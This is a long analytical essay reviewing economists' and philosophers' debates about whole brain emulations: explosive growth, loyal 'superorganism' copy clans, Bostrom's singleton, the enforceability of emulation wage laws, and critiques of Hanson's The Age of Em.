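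Better technology could make growth faster still. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first, and think the growth rate will double after every one to five of these doublings. They point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so even physical systems with brains can reproduce quickly.

Monthly doubling might then arrive too late to matter much. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, it takes about five and a half years to fall below a month. The economy has by then grown 4,096-fold. They see room for world energy use to grow between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, so if energy use rose in step with output, little or none of that room might be left. They arrive at faster growth because they count humanoid robots, which number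 fewer than 100,000 and so have room to increase a billionfold. Mines, factories and power stations start from a far larger base, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one of these could limit the growth in robots.

### Tasks that machines leave undone

Hanson's scale of jobs assumes that each job makes the others more valuable, but that enormous output in some jobs can compensate for a shortage in others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another, and Hanson's equation sets it at exactly one.

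Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set it at 0.3. Tasks then behave like links in a chain, and the scarcest ones limit everything. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They assume that desk work accounts for a third of output. At a low σ, automating all of it without limit would raise output by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple, and at Hanson's value of one it would become infinite. The whole dispute therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy anything like this one.

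The small gain also depends on leaving the other tasks as they were, although displaced office workers could move into them. Binder, who allows for such moves, argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could switch to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives less than a fourfold increase for the same case.

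Their full simulations do let workers move, and growth still picks up slowly. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The figures are preliminary and rest on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step the two economists call heroic. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), automation will come sooner than Jones allows, and growth will be at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Even at that rate, an economy takes more than two and a half years to double.

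Emulations should run into fewer of these weak links than earlier machines did. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and calming a confused patient with dementia at night. An emulated electrician would know how to do the wiring and would need only a good enough robotic body. Some families would still want a human nurse, but a shortage of nurses doesn't stop a country from making steel or weapons. If emulations work as promised, they come closer to the case in which machines do everything, and Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth in that case.

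The remaining work takes time regardless of who does it. Concrete has to harden, a new chip factory has to raise the share of its chips that work, and crops have to grow. An engineer who thinks at a thousand times human speed can redesign these processes but still has to wait for the test results.

### Trade and imitation

A national lead also depends on what other countries do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this for advanced AI. If every country has the technology and larger economies grow faster, the largest pulls ahead. But countries that trade grow together, as one larger economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the others could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by refusing to trade.

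A country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) also compared the nations that now lead in AI with those that industrialised early.

No country makes everything it needs, however, and advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A large leader growing very fast could accept that loss for a while, but a country with a thousandth of world output could not, because it would lose its supply of computers just when more computers would mean more workers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued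 that even a small nation could do it with a large enough head start, provided that the countries it was overtaking chose neither to attack it nor to impose a very strong embargo.

Forethought's main doubt is that the leader has to invent each technology, while others can imitate it by buying it, stealing it or taking it apart. Emulations would be especially easy to imitate, because anyone who obtains a copy gets the worker's skills along with the technology. A country that bans emulations could catch up this way only after changing the law, and it would have lost time by then. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

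Fourfold production is a serious military advantage, though it may not be enough to disarm an opponent with nuclear weapons. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links can increase danger even while they slow growth, because an attacker can do great harm by damaging one link. An economy that depends on a few chip factories and a large electricity supply would give its rivals obvious targets.

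### Copies that accept deletion

In his 2010 paper, Shulman assumes monthly or weekly doubling and argues that the competition would be won by superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. One source of their advantage is that they can delete a tired worker and start a fresh copy from its best hour, as described earlier. For jobs longer than an hour, Shulman suggests letting the emulation study the problem first, saving it again once it knows enough, and running many short-lived copies from that point.

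He compares this gain to a one-time multiplier on output, which limits what a country loses by forbidding it. In Hanson's formula, a single jump in productivity doesn't change the later growth rate. A threefold jump equals about one and a half doublings, which take less than two months if the economy doubles monthly.

Training could matter more because its gains build on each other. An owner could teach a million copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the others to free up their computers. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise its productivity enough to justify the experiments. A country that banned this research would fall further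 behind with each round.

The same method produces loyalty. The owner tests copies in staged situations, inspects their software and saves a version with the right motives. Any copy might change its mind after enough new experiences, so the owner replaces each one after a limited time with a fresh copy of the saved version.

Such a life would repel most people, but Shulman thinks that enough would accept it. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers who answered thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might take the relaxed attitude to deletion that Hanson had described in 1994. Others might give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do, and more readily if another copy could take up their plans. A person who cares only about her own future copies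 would want them to help each other, so she has a reason to make them care about each other.

Competition would then favour these groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of computing costs $4 and an ordinary emulation produces $4 of work in that time. A superorganism that produces $6 of work in the same hour can pay more for it. As the superorganism expands, it bids the price above $4, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage could let a superorganism take over most of the market.

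Superorganisms would also find it easier to limit their numbers, which Hanson had seen as the way for a copy family to recover the cost of training. Their copies share the group's aims, so they could agree not to multiply too far. Other owners might use patents to limit copying, but pirates would have an enormous incentive to violate them.

### War after a 90 percent loss

Shulman warns that a less regulated country could outgrow its rivals and force its practices on them, and argues that superorganisms might be readier to use that force. For example, two powers might have weapons of mass destruction such that whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. Members of a superorganism would see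 it as little different from everyday deletion, as long as saved copies remained and someone could build new hardware.

The example shows a real weakness in deterrence, which works by threatening something the other side values. But the survivors still lose 90 percent of their machines. Recovering from that loss takes a little over three doublings, which is three or four months if the economy doubles monthly and more than three years if it doubles annually. Meanwhile, a third power that stayed out of the war, began as the attacker's equal and grows at the same rate will stay ten times larger. A superorganism that cared only about its long-term position would therefore have good reason to avoid such a war, unless it faced only one rival or could seize a great deal from the loser.

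### Inspectors who cannot carry secrets home

Trusted copies also give governments a new way to keep agreements. Inspection often causes problems for arms-control treaties, because a state that lets foreign inspectors in worries about what else they will learn. Shulman imagines two states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, that want to restrict a dangerous technology but don't trust each other to comply.

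Both states contribute copies to joint inspection teams. Each team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects the copies from tampering. All the members examine the same incoming data, and each can independently warn the outside world of a violation. The teams may send only public messages that are too short to hide a code. The operators regularly restore every inspector to an earlier saved version, so it forgets what it saw. A state can then admit the teams to sensitive sites without revealing the sites' layout to its rival.

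Shulman thinks that enough of these agreements could eventually join many superorganisms into a single world order, which Bostrom calls a singleton. The superorganisms would have a reason to want this, because under unrestrained competition a lineage might have to adopt any change that raised its output, even one that risked insanity or a change of values. Members who wanted to stay as they were could prefer a treaty that let everyone stop making such changes.

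The proposal contradicts the idea that emulations make control impossible, because the cheap copies with known motives that speed up the race also make a truce easier to check. It helps a country that refuses emulations less, since that country can offer only human inspectors, whose minds nobody can restore to an earlier state. Negotiations may also be too slow. If the leader's output doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold during a year of treaty talks, although emulated diplomats might negotiate much faster than human ones.

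Both sides would also have to trust the hardware running the open program and be confident that there were no secret installations outside the inspected sites. Shulman doesn't say how they would gain either assurance.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that shared values would spread so far. He observed that animals and human organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large scale. A team shares more values than a firm, and a firm more than a nation. Shared values don't guarantee coordination either, since people who want exactly the same thing can still get in each other's way.

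Hanson thought that superorganisms would also be less adaptable. Suppose one copy of a mind spends a year learning tax law and another spends it learning bridge design. If engineers can't merge the two minds, the group has to either keep both, whose values may drift apart, or return to a single saved version that knows less about each trade than its specialist does. The version that is most productive on average may be much worse at every particular job than the best worker for that job. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so selecting for even greater loyalty might make them less mentally agile.

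He also argued that ordinary institutions could provide most of the benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. The emulation would only need to be willing to honour a contract, which is less demanding than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other copy families, and extending those rights to dealings within a family would take little extra effort.

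Hanson expected many workers in a trade to be copies of the same intensively trained emulation, and he conceded that this would help them coordinate somewhat better. He saw no reason why this would grow into a group that ran a civilisation.

His reply weakens Shulman's war example in particular. An emulation that has agreed to end when its money runs out hasn't agreed to die in a nuclear exchange, so a nation of such emulations would have much the same reasons to fear retaliation as a nation of humans. But the argument about regulation still holds. If contracts let firms use short-lived copies as productively as a superorganism could, a government that forbids those contracts gives up about as much output as one that forbids superorganisms.

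Joint inspection is more plausible than the rest of Shulman's scheme because it needs only small teams that stay loyal for a short time before operators restore them to an earlier state. Hanson accepts that loyalty is easiest to achieve in small groups. Two governments could staff such teams even if most of their emulated citizens shared no common purpose, as long as each government trusted the copies it sent.

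## 2004 to 2014: whether laws could be enforced

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether the things people value would survive unrestrained competition, six years before Shulman asked which emulations would win it. Bostrom thought they might not survive, and that no country acting alone could protect them for long.

According to Bostrom, living standards have risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than the population. Copying emulations could reverse this, because their number might double in days. A government that promised every emulation a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

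### What competition could remove

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts buys time on a specialist arithmetic module. Later it buys language the same way, and finally it pays another module to make decisions about its life. Emulations that still do everything themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up rich and technologically advanced but with no conscious beings in it.

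In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but their lives are empty. Humour, friendship, sport and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an emulation earn a living. The most successful workers might do nothing but repetitive labour that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Showing off offers some hope that wit and music might survive among emulations, as evidence of a good mind, but Bostrom doubts it. Animals and people put great effort into showing off, and a peacock's tail is good evidence of health because it takes a lot of resources to grow. Emulations, however, reproduce by copying, so they have no mates to impress, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide evidence of its quality more easily. Even if showing off survived, it might take a form that nobody would value for its own sake.

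Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, and they only partly fit Hanson's forecast. That forecast ends once engineers can merge and split minds, which they probably could do if they could trade modules. The lineages that succeed in Hanson's forecast also still take useful holidays. How bleak their lives became would depend on how much rest and pleasure a good worker needs.

### Why Bostrom turned to a singleton

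Bostrom thinks a government would fail to stop ruthless competitors from coming into existence, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. He prefers to change which traits succeed. Unlike a ban, a tax on outsourcing mental functions, combined with subsidies for minds that keep their full range, would still allow outsourcing where it is most useful.

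He also considers leaving the matter to individuals, who could spend their own money on the kinds of life they value. But more productive rivals might rob them or buy influence over the law, and their own values might drift. Each person would also be tempted to let others pay to preserve a way of life that everyone wants to continue.

A country that adopts Bostrom's taxes and subsidies loses some output relative to rivals that don't. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the taxes make one country's output take 10 percent longer to double. By the time the unregulated country has doubled its output eleven times, the regulated one has doubled its output ten times and is half as large. That takes eleven months if the unregulated economy doubles monthly, and eleven years if it doubles yearly. Bostrom adds that a government that foresees this decline may drop its protections before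 it has lost anything.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere accept and enforce. It might step in only when some development threatened its basic rules. But he warns that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

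Bostrom's argument is stronger for the whole future than for one country over a few decades. He distinguishes between losing everything to competitors and holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He regards both as disasters because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives. But voters might accept a shrinking share if they could defend what they had.

### The laws Hughes proposed

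The main practical question in the exchange between Hanson and Hughes became whether a government could enforce such protections at home. Hughes had attacked Hanson's 1994 paper in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and Hanson answered on a mailing list in March 2006. They spent much of the debate on whether Hanson had advocated the future he described, which he denied. But Hughes also proposed a set of laws.

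Hughes would limit how many copies an emulation could make. He thought this wronged nobody, because people who don't yet exist have no rights. Hanson leaned towards counting possible people too, so he saw the lives a limit would prevent as a reason against it, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes would also cap the working week at 50 hours, outlaw drugs and implants that make workers loyal, and require every emulation to keep at least 30 percent of its computing time for its own unpaid pursuits. He favoured a basic income paid for by redistribution from rich to poor. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he wanted strong regulation to slow it down.

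The 50-hour limit would have to count the emulation's own hours, because an emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through 50 hours in three minutes. The rule on computing time avoids this problem because a faster emulation uses proportionally more computing. But it would have odd effects on short-lived copies, since a copy that its owner started for one hour's work and then deleted would be entitled to 18 minutes off.

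The computing rule would put a country at a fairly small disadvantage. If an emulation can work for only 70 percent of its running time, each hour of work takes 43 percent more computing. In Hanson's growth model, a one-off loss of this size puts a country about half a doubling behind an unregulated rival, which is two weeks if economies double monthly and six months if they double yearly. Many emulations would need some of the non-working time for rest anyway. A tight limit on copies would be a much larger disadvantage, because the growing number of workers drives the boom.

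Hughes accepted that his rules would lead to fewer emulations. He compared the rules to compulsory schooling laws, which make children a cost to their parents instead of a source of labour. Hanson said that pay could stay far above the cost of creating another emulation only if governments prevented the vast majority of emulations from existing, which would require population controls far more draconian than China's.

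Hughes expected cheaper surveillance to make enforcement possible. He used speeding as an example. He broke the speed limit every day on his drive to work but had received only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeding driver would take about ten times as many traffic police, which no state could afford, but a tracking device in each car could do it cheaply. Voters could then decide whether they wanted to keep the limit. Hughes expected the cost of monitoring computers to fall in the same way, so that the main question would become how much privacy people would give up. He admitted that democracies sometimes answer that question badly.

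### A firm of 10,000 copies

Hanson replied that the more a law raises wages, the more people gain by breaking it. In his example, the hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year, and the law sets an emulation's wage at $100 a year. An emulation wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of itself would cost $10,000, plus whatever it costs to hide the computers.

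Smith's decision also depends on his chance of getting caught. In symbols, which Hanson does not use, Smith gains by cheating if

w − c − h > pF

where w is the legal wage, c the cost of running one copy for a year, h the yearly cost of hiding it, p the chance that inspectors catch him in a given year, and F the fine per copy.

The table shows how the temptation changes with the cost of hardware. It keeps the legal wage at $100 and the workforce at 10,000, and leaves out the cost of hiding. The last column gives the total fine at which Smith would break even if he had a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year.

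| Yearly cost of one copy | Cost of the hidden workforce | Saving from cheating | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $50 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| $10 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $9 million |
| $1 | $10,000 | $990,000 | $9.9 million |

Smith saves 90 percent of his wage bill if a copy costs a tenth of the legal wage. Cheaper hardware would add little to that saving, but he would have much less equipment to buy and hide.

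Fines of this size may exceed everything Smith owns, so a government would also need other penalties, such as seizing his hardware. Threatening his life might not deter him if he has saved copies and does not much mind being deleted. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise this problem for groups like Shulman's superorganisms and suggest that governments may have to direct penalties at the group's aims, or at whoever created its members.

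Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, so a wage that would otherwise be $1 a year could rise to about $10 at most. He did not derive this limit from his example. By the inequality above, the highest enforceable wage is c + h + pF, so if hardware costs $1, a limit of $10 means that the cost of hiding a copy and the expected fine add up to $9. Hanson estimated neither. A government could enforce a higher wage by making hiding more expensive or catching more offenders.

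### What would give the copies away

Hanson assumed that the copies would not complain, because they are all John Smith and agreed to the plan. But he also said in the debate that copies would soon diverge enough for the law to treat most of them as separate people. A copy that has spent a year working for nothing while lawful workers earn $100 might change its mind, especially if the government offered back pay to anyone who reported a hidden employer. If each of the 10,000 copies independently had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting Smith in a given year, he would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year. He could reduce this risk by cutting off their outside contacts or restarting them often from an earlier saved version, but both would make it harder for them to deal with customers or learn on the job.

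Hanson thought that, without informers, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation at close to the efficiency of purpose-built hardware. Running a copy on a computer a hundred times less efficient would cost $100 a year, no less than hiring a lawful worker. So if ordinary office machines were that inefficient, inspectors could ignore them and concentrate on specialised hardware.

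Hanson suggested instead estimating how many people a firm needs to produce what it sells. If Smith reports 100 employees and delivers the work of 10,000, an auditor will want an explanation. Smith might say that his software is unusually good or that his employees run a hundred times faster than usual. The auditor could check the claim about speed against the firm's computers, but only after finding all of them. Where software already does much of the work, the number of employees is a poor guide to how much a firm can produce, so this method would catch careless owners more easily than skilled ones.

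Power use helps to detect emulations when they are expensive to run. Most of the scenarios in Sandberg's simulation need much more energy for each emulation than a living brain, which uses about 20 watts. If each needed a thousand times as much, Smith's 10,000 copies would draw 200 megawatts, and no electricity company would overlook a customer that size. But in Hanson's example a copy costs $1 a year. Even if the whole dollar went on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each copy could draw only a little over 1 watt, and all 10,000 together would use about as much power as ten American homes.

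An electricity meter also doesn't show what a computer is doing. It might lead inspectors to an unregistered data centre, but it would not reveal emulated workers hidden in a registered one that has a good reason to use power.

### When some firms cheat

Hughes pointed out that people break tax and minimum-wage laws everywhere, and that governments respond by improving enforcement instead of abandoning the laws. How much evasion a law can withstand depends on its purpose. A tax on emulations raises money even if some owners avoid it. A basic income is also partly protected from evasion, because a hidden copy can't claim it without revealing that it exists. But if the government paid a basic income to every copy it found, owners might make copies just to register them.

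Wages are harder to protect, since honest firms have to compete with dishonest ones. Suppose hiding a copy costs $20 a year and the expected fine is $30. With $1 for hardware, a hidden worker costs $51, so Smith can charge about half as much as a lawful competitor. He will keep taking its customers unless hiding gets harder as he grows. It probably does, because a larger business needs more machines and has more customers who might talk. Hidden firms would then stop growing when adding another hidden worker cost $100, the same as a lawful one, and firms that obey the law would keep the rest of the market.

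Limits on copying are harder to enforce. If hidden copies double every month, inspectors have to find and shut down half of them every month to keep the number steady, whereas they would have a year to do this if the copies doubled yearly. The same partial enforcement can therefore control hidden copying in a slowly growing economy but fail completely in a fast-growing one. Hidden copying also depends on the supply of hardware, since every copy needs a computer to run on.

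### Free wage zones

Even if a country enforced its wage laws perfectly, there could still be what Hanson called "free wage zones", places where legal limits on emulation wages do not apply. A firm in such a zone could pay its workers $1 and sell their services to customers in a country that requires $100. Hanson concluded that governments would have to prevent these zones, which would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

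They had reached the same conclusion as Bostrom by considering a single employer's costs. In his closing remarks, Hughes praised Bostrom for asking what collective action could prevent an unattractive future, but doubted that most people would welcome rule by a despot or a superintelligent machine. He also rejected another participant's suggestion that a friendly AI could keep humans and emulations in separate regions. Somebody would have to enforce the borders, and Hughes wanted that authority to be accountable to voters.

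A zone abroad undercuts wages, but it doesn't stop a government from protecting emulations on its own territory from torture or requiring time off for them. The government could also forbid its firms to buy from suppliers that pay less than the legal wage. That would make services more expensive at home and wouldn't help exporters, so the wage law would slow the country's growth. Global rules wouldn't necessarily require a world government. An agreement might be enough if it included every state with a large stock of suitable computers and used something like Shulman's forgetful inspectors to check compliance.

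### Whether a minimum wage would lead to slavery

John Smith's copies are volunteers, but Hanson argued in a later blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, that the same gap between wages and costs would tempt people to use unwilling workers. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the going wage is $100, a criminal could steal a copy of a good worker, run it on a secret computer and torture it into working.

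Hanson based the argument on the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom in Russia. Landowners gain by enslaving a worker only if a free worker would cost them much more than food, clothing and shelter. By 1300 western Europe was so crowded that free labour cost little more than subsistence, and serfdom had died out. In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder let settlers take the steppe from nomads, which made land plentiful and workers scarce. Free workers' wages would have risen, so the ruling class tied peasants to the land. Hanson concluded that letting wages fall close to subsistence would protect emulations from slavery better than a minimum wage would, because hidden slavery would be hard to detect without continually inspecting anything that might contain a computer.

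The comparison explains why someone might want slaves, but doesn't show that they could keep them. Russian landowners had the state's support, whereas a kidnapper of emulations would have to hide from the state.

The argument also applies to any rule that makes lawful workers more expensive than hidden ones, including the tax on copies that Hanson recommended in 1994. If a copy costs $10 to run, a $90 tax creates the same incentive to hide it as a $100 minimum wage. A small tax creates only a small incentive, so the argument is a stronger case against a large cost gap than against regulation in general.

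Even if wages were low, people would have other reasons to steal minds. A copy of an emulation with a rare skill is worth a great deal even if ordinary workers are cheap, and its captor avoids paying for the training. Hanson himself wrote in *The Age of Em* that most emulations would fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Some people would also mistreat emulations for pleasure. The writer of a forum comment, *A world of competing human emulations*, worries that owners of private servers could do anything they liked without being detected. The commenter adds that democratic governments respect their people partly because the people could overthrow them, while emulations shut inside private servers would have no such power.

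Bostrom and Shulman therefore want society to be able to govern any hardware that can hold a mind, including private computers. They compare the officials needed for this to child protection services. Inspectors who forget what they see, like those Shulman described, could search private machines without exposing their owners' lawful secrets. Bostrom and Shulman also expect minimum wages and safety rules to apply inside computers if most people live and work there. But they warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

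Inspection on this scale is as intrusive as Hanson feared. But a society that wants to prevent hidden slavery needs some inspection even if wages fall to subsistence, so the minimum wage adds to an existing burden.

### Who controls the computing time

Governments would also have to protect honest owners. Eckersley and Sandberg's warning about stolen processing time makes sense because a thief who breaks into computers that run emulations gains more than the data he might take from an ordinary company. He can run workers of his own on them, who can earn money for him or break into more computers.

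The same difference applies to war because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, an army that kills a country's human population destroys the country's ability to produce. An attacker who replaces its emulations and leaves the hardware intact takes over production. If many computers share the same weakness, one attack could capture a large part of an economy. If nobody can tell who carried it out, the threat of retaliation deters attackers much less. Weak security therefore gives states more to gain from attacking and more reason to fear that a rival will attack first.

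Good security would make the laws Hughes wanted harder to enforce, because a computer that keeps out thieves can also keep out inspectors. Unlike thieves, governments can openly order an owner to unlock a machine and punish a refusal, but only if they know about the machine. A well-protected computer in a secret location could hide both volunteers and slaves.

Eckersley and Sandberg apply similar reasoning to research. If owners can keep their computers secure, publishing emulation methods and software should make emulation safer, but if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour open science and free software. Openness would make it harder for one country to gain a long lead, but it would also give John Smith the software he needs.

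The early emulation they prefer would also make laws easier to enforce. In Sandberg's simulation, the hardware for the first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion if computing power is the last requirement to arrive. At those prices, 10,000 hidden workers would need at least $10 billion of equipment, which few criminals could buy and fewer could hide. Cheating would also save little, because running a copy would cost about as much as hiring a person.

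The advantage would not last long. Suppose the law fixes the wage at what an emulation costs to run when the technology arrives, and computer prices then halve every two years, as Hanson assumed in his growth model. After two years, running a hidden copy costs half the legal wage, and after less than seven years it costs a tenth. A government would have those years to register suitable hardware, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries. If emulation arrived only after computers had become very cheap, the government would have to do all this while hidden copying was already profitable.

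Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people could then be among the first emulations. Later writers have questioned whether anyone should hurry. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the research might first produce partial emulations, which reproduce some useful brain functions but not a whole person, and that AI developers could use them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak and that purpose-built AI will probably remain more competitive at mental work.

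## 2016: The Age of Em and its critics

Hanson and Hughes had argued about which laws a government could enforce on emulations, and both assumed that humans would have a say in writing those laws. *The Age of Em* gives reason to doubt that assumption. In the society it describes, humans own a great deal but do almost no work, and a typical emulation lives through a thousand years in one calendar year. Reviewers disagreed about who would be in charge of this society, partly because they meant different things by "in charge".

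### What the book adds to the 1994 paper

The lawyers in Hanson's 1994 paper multiplied because they would work for little, but in the book he gives more weight to ability. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy families, which he calls clans, and compares their members to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he estimated that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred people.

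Once pay is close to running cost, a small advantage is enough to win a job, as it was for Shulman's superorganisms. An emulation that gets 10 percent more done in an hour can charge slightly more than running cost and still beat a rival who charges only running cost. The employer can then fill any other openings with copies of the winner, leaving none for the rival.

Hanson expects copies that last only a few hours, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An emulation that works for eight hours a day and rests for sixteen needs a computer for all twenty-four. A copy that starts rested, works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware for each hour of work, as Hanson explained in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, but whatever it learns disappears with it. As in 1994, Hanson expects the workers to see such an end as little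 worse than forgetting part of a day.

A copy could also retire instead of ending. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so retirement is cheap for a copy willing to run slowly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagines an emulation that has $10 in savings and would have to pay $100 for a year at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed, a year costs 10 cents, which a 1 percent return on the savings would cover indefinitely. The retiree would experience about one week every twenty years, and Alexander suspects that a war would destroy the data centre long before the first week was over.

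Ordinary humans would be in a similar position, living on investments instead of wages, as in the 1994 paper. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that they become the retirees of the new economy, but he expects people to starve if they have no assets and get no help from charity or government. Humans would have to buy those assets while they can still earn wages. "After is too late", he says in the answers that Afflictor reproduces. He thinks the change could take as little as five years once it begins, so they may not have long. The era that follows might last only a year or two, and he doesn't claim to know what comes next.

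### The first places to admit emulations

Hanson told both Gizmodo and Reddit users that the few places to adopt emulations quickly would come to dominate the world. He expected many jurisdictions to regulate emulations eventually, but thought competition would work against those whose rules put them at a disadvantage. On Reddit he added that the change might lead to conflict, and that emulations might retaliate against places that had tried to hold them back. A country that refused emulations would therefore risk retaliation as well as relative poverty.

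Based on this forecast, he told MIT IDE that governments should be ready to relax their rules quickly enough for emulations to develop nearby. He also said that parents might teach their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.

The book has more to say about the world after this transition, when most emulations have crowded into a few city-states. *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, describes the book as mainly about what happens once regulatory obstacles are gone. Caplan thinks they would remain, because even the most welcoming governments have plenty of regulations, especially for technologies that threaten the people in power, and something as simple as zoning could hold up construction. Hanson asks whether such obstacles could last when removing them might let a city or nation dominate the world.

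The wealth from emulations would tempt a government only if its members expected to share in it. A ruler who thinks emulations will soon take over the state has a reason to keep them out, no matter how rich they would make it.

Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brains of successful people at the peak of their careers. In most countries, a clinic that did this to a healthy volunteer would face prosecution for homicide. A country could therefore keep out the first emulations for years without passing any law about them. The "few places" that hosted them would also have to make an exception in their criminal law, or at least choose not to prosecute.

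### Whether to expect emulations at all

In *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2016) answered no, noting that none of the few people he knew with expertise in neuroscience had ever mentioned the scenario. Hanson, in *Tyler Says Never Ems*, replied that phone experts in 1960 didn't chat about mobile phones either. He thought that nearly all neuroscientists, if asked directly, would say that modelling brain cells well enough was a matter of when, not if. The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin, who had reviewed the book for The Wall Street Journal, agreed in a comment and said that he doubted only the timing. One expert's opinion and Hanson's guess about the others show that the idea is respectable, but not that it is likely.

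Cowen also distrusted forecasters who claim expertise in many fields but can't convince the specialists in each. Hanson answered that the question needs experts on brain cells, computing costs and economics in turn. This is true, but relying on several fields also gives the forecast more places to fail. If four independent steps each have a 70 percent chance of being right, all four are right only 24 percent of the time. Hanson's claims for the book are modest, and he thinks a scenario with a 1 percent chance of happening can deserve a book.

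Cowen's remaining reason was that market prices, even those of 100-year bonds, show no sign of emulations. This is decent evidence against emulations arriving in the next decade or two, but almost none against Hanson's guess of a century. Suppose a 100-year bond pays 4 percent interest and sells at its face value. Payments due after the fiftieth year make up about 14 percent of its price, so a one in ten chance that emulations will make those payments worthless should lower the price by only 1.4 percent, which an economist would struggle to detect. If Hanson's guess is right, the bond will already have matured when emulations arrive.

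### Docile workers and human owners

Caplan puts the chance of emulations within a century at about 1 percent. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concludes that humans will stay in charge of politics and business if emulations are psychologically like robots, but that emulations will probably do terrible things to us if they are like humans. He expects the robot-like kind, because employers will choose whom to copy and will prefer humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he argues from the history of slavery that docile workers are also cheaper to manage, since their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them.

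Hanson agrees that employers will look for whoever is most productive, but denies that those people are like robots. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who fit the description. Much of their disagreement about the book depends on whether the most productive workers are robot-like. Caplan checked five random pages and judged the book about 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from the same list, and only 31 percent without the objections that assumed robot-like minds.

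The evidence from today's best workers is weaker than Hanson suggests, because they succeeded in a labour market where people can resign and nobody can copy the most loyal candidate. An employer who could test copies might find someone both brilliant and devoted. Such a person could still have a personality, contrary to what Caplan supposes. Loyal soldiers and monks fall in love with ideas, quarrel with each other and make excuses.

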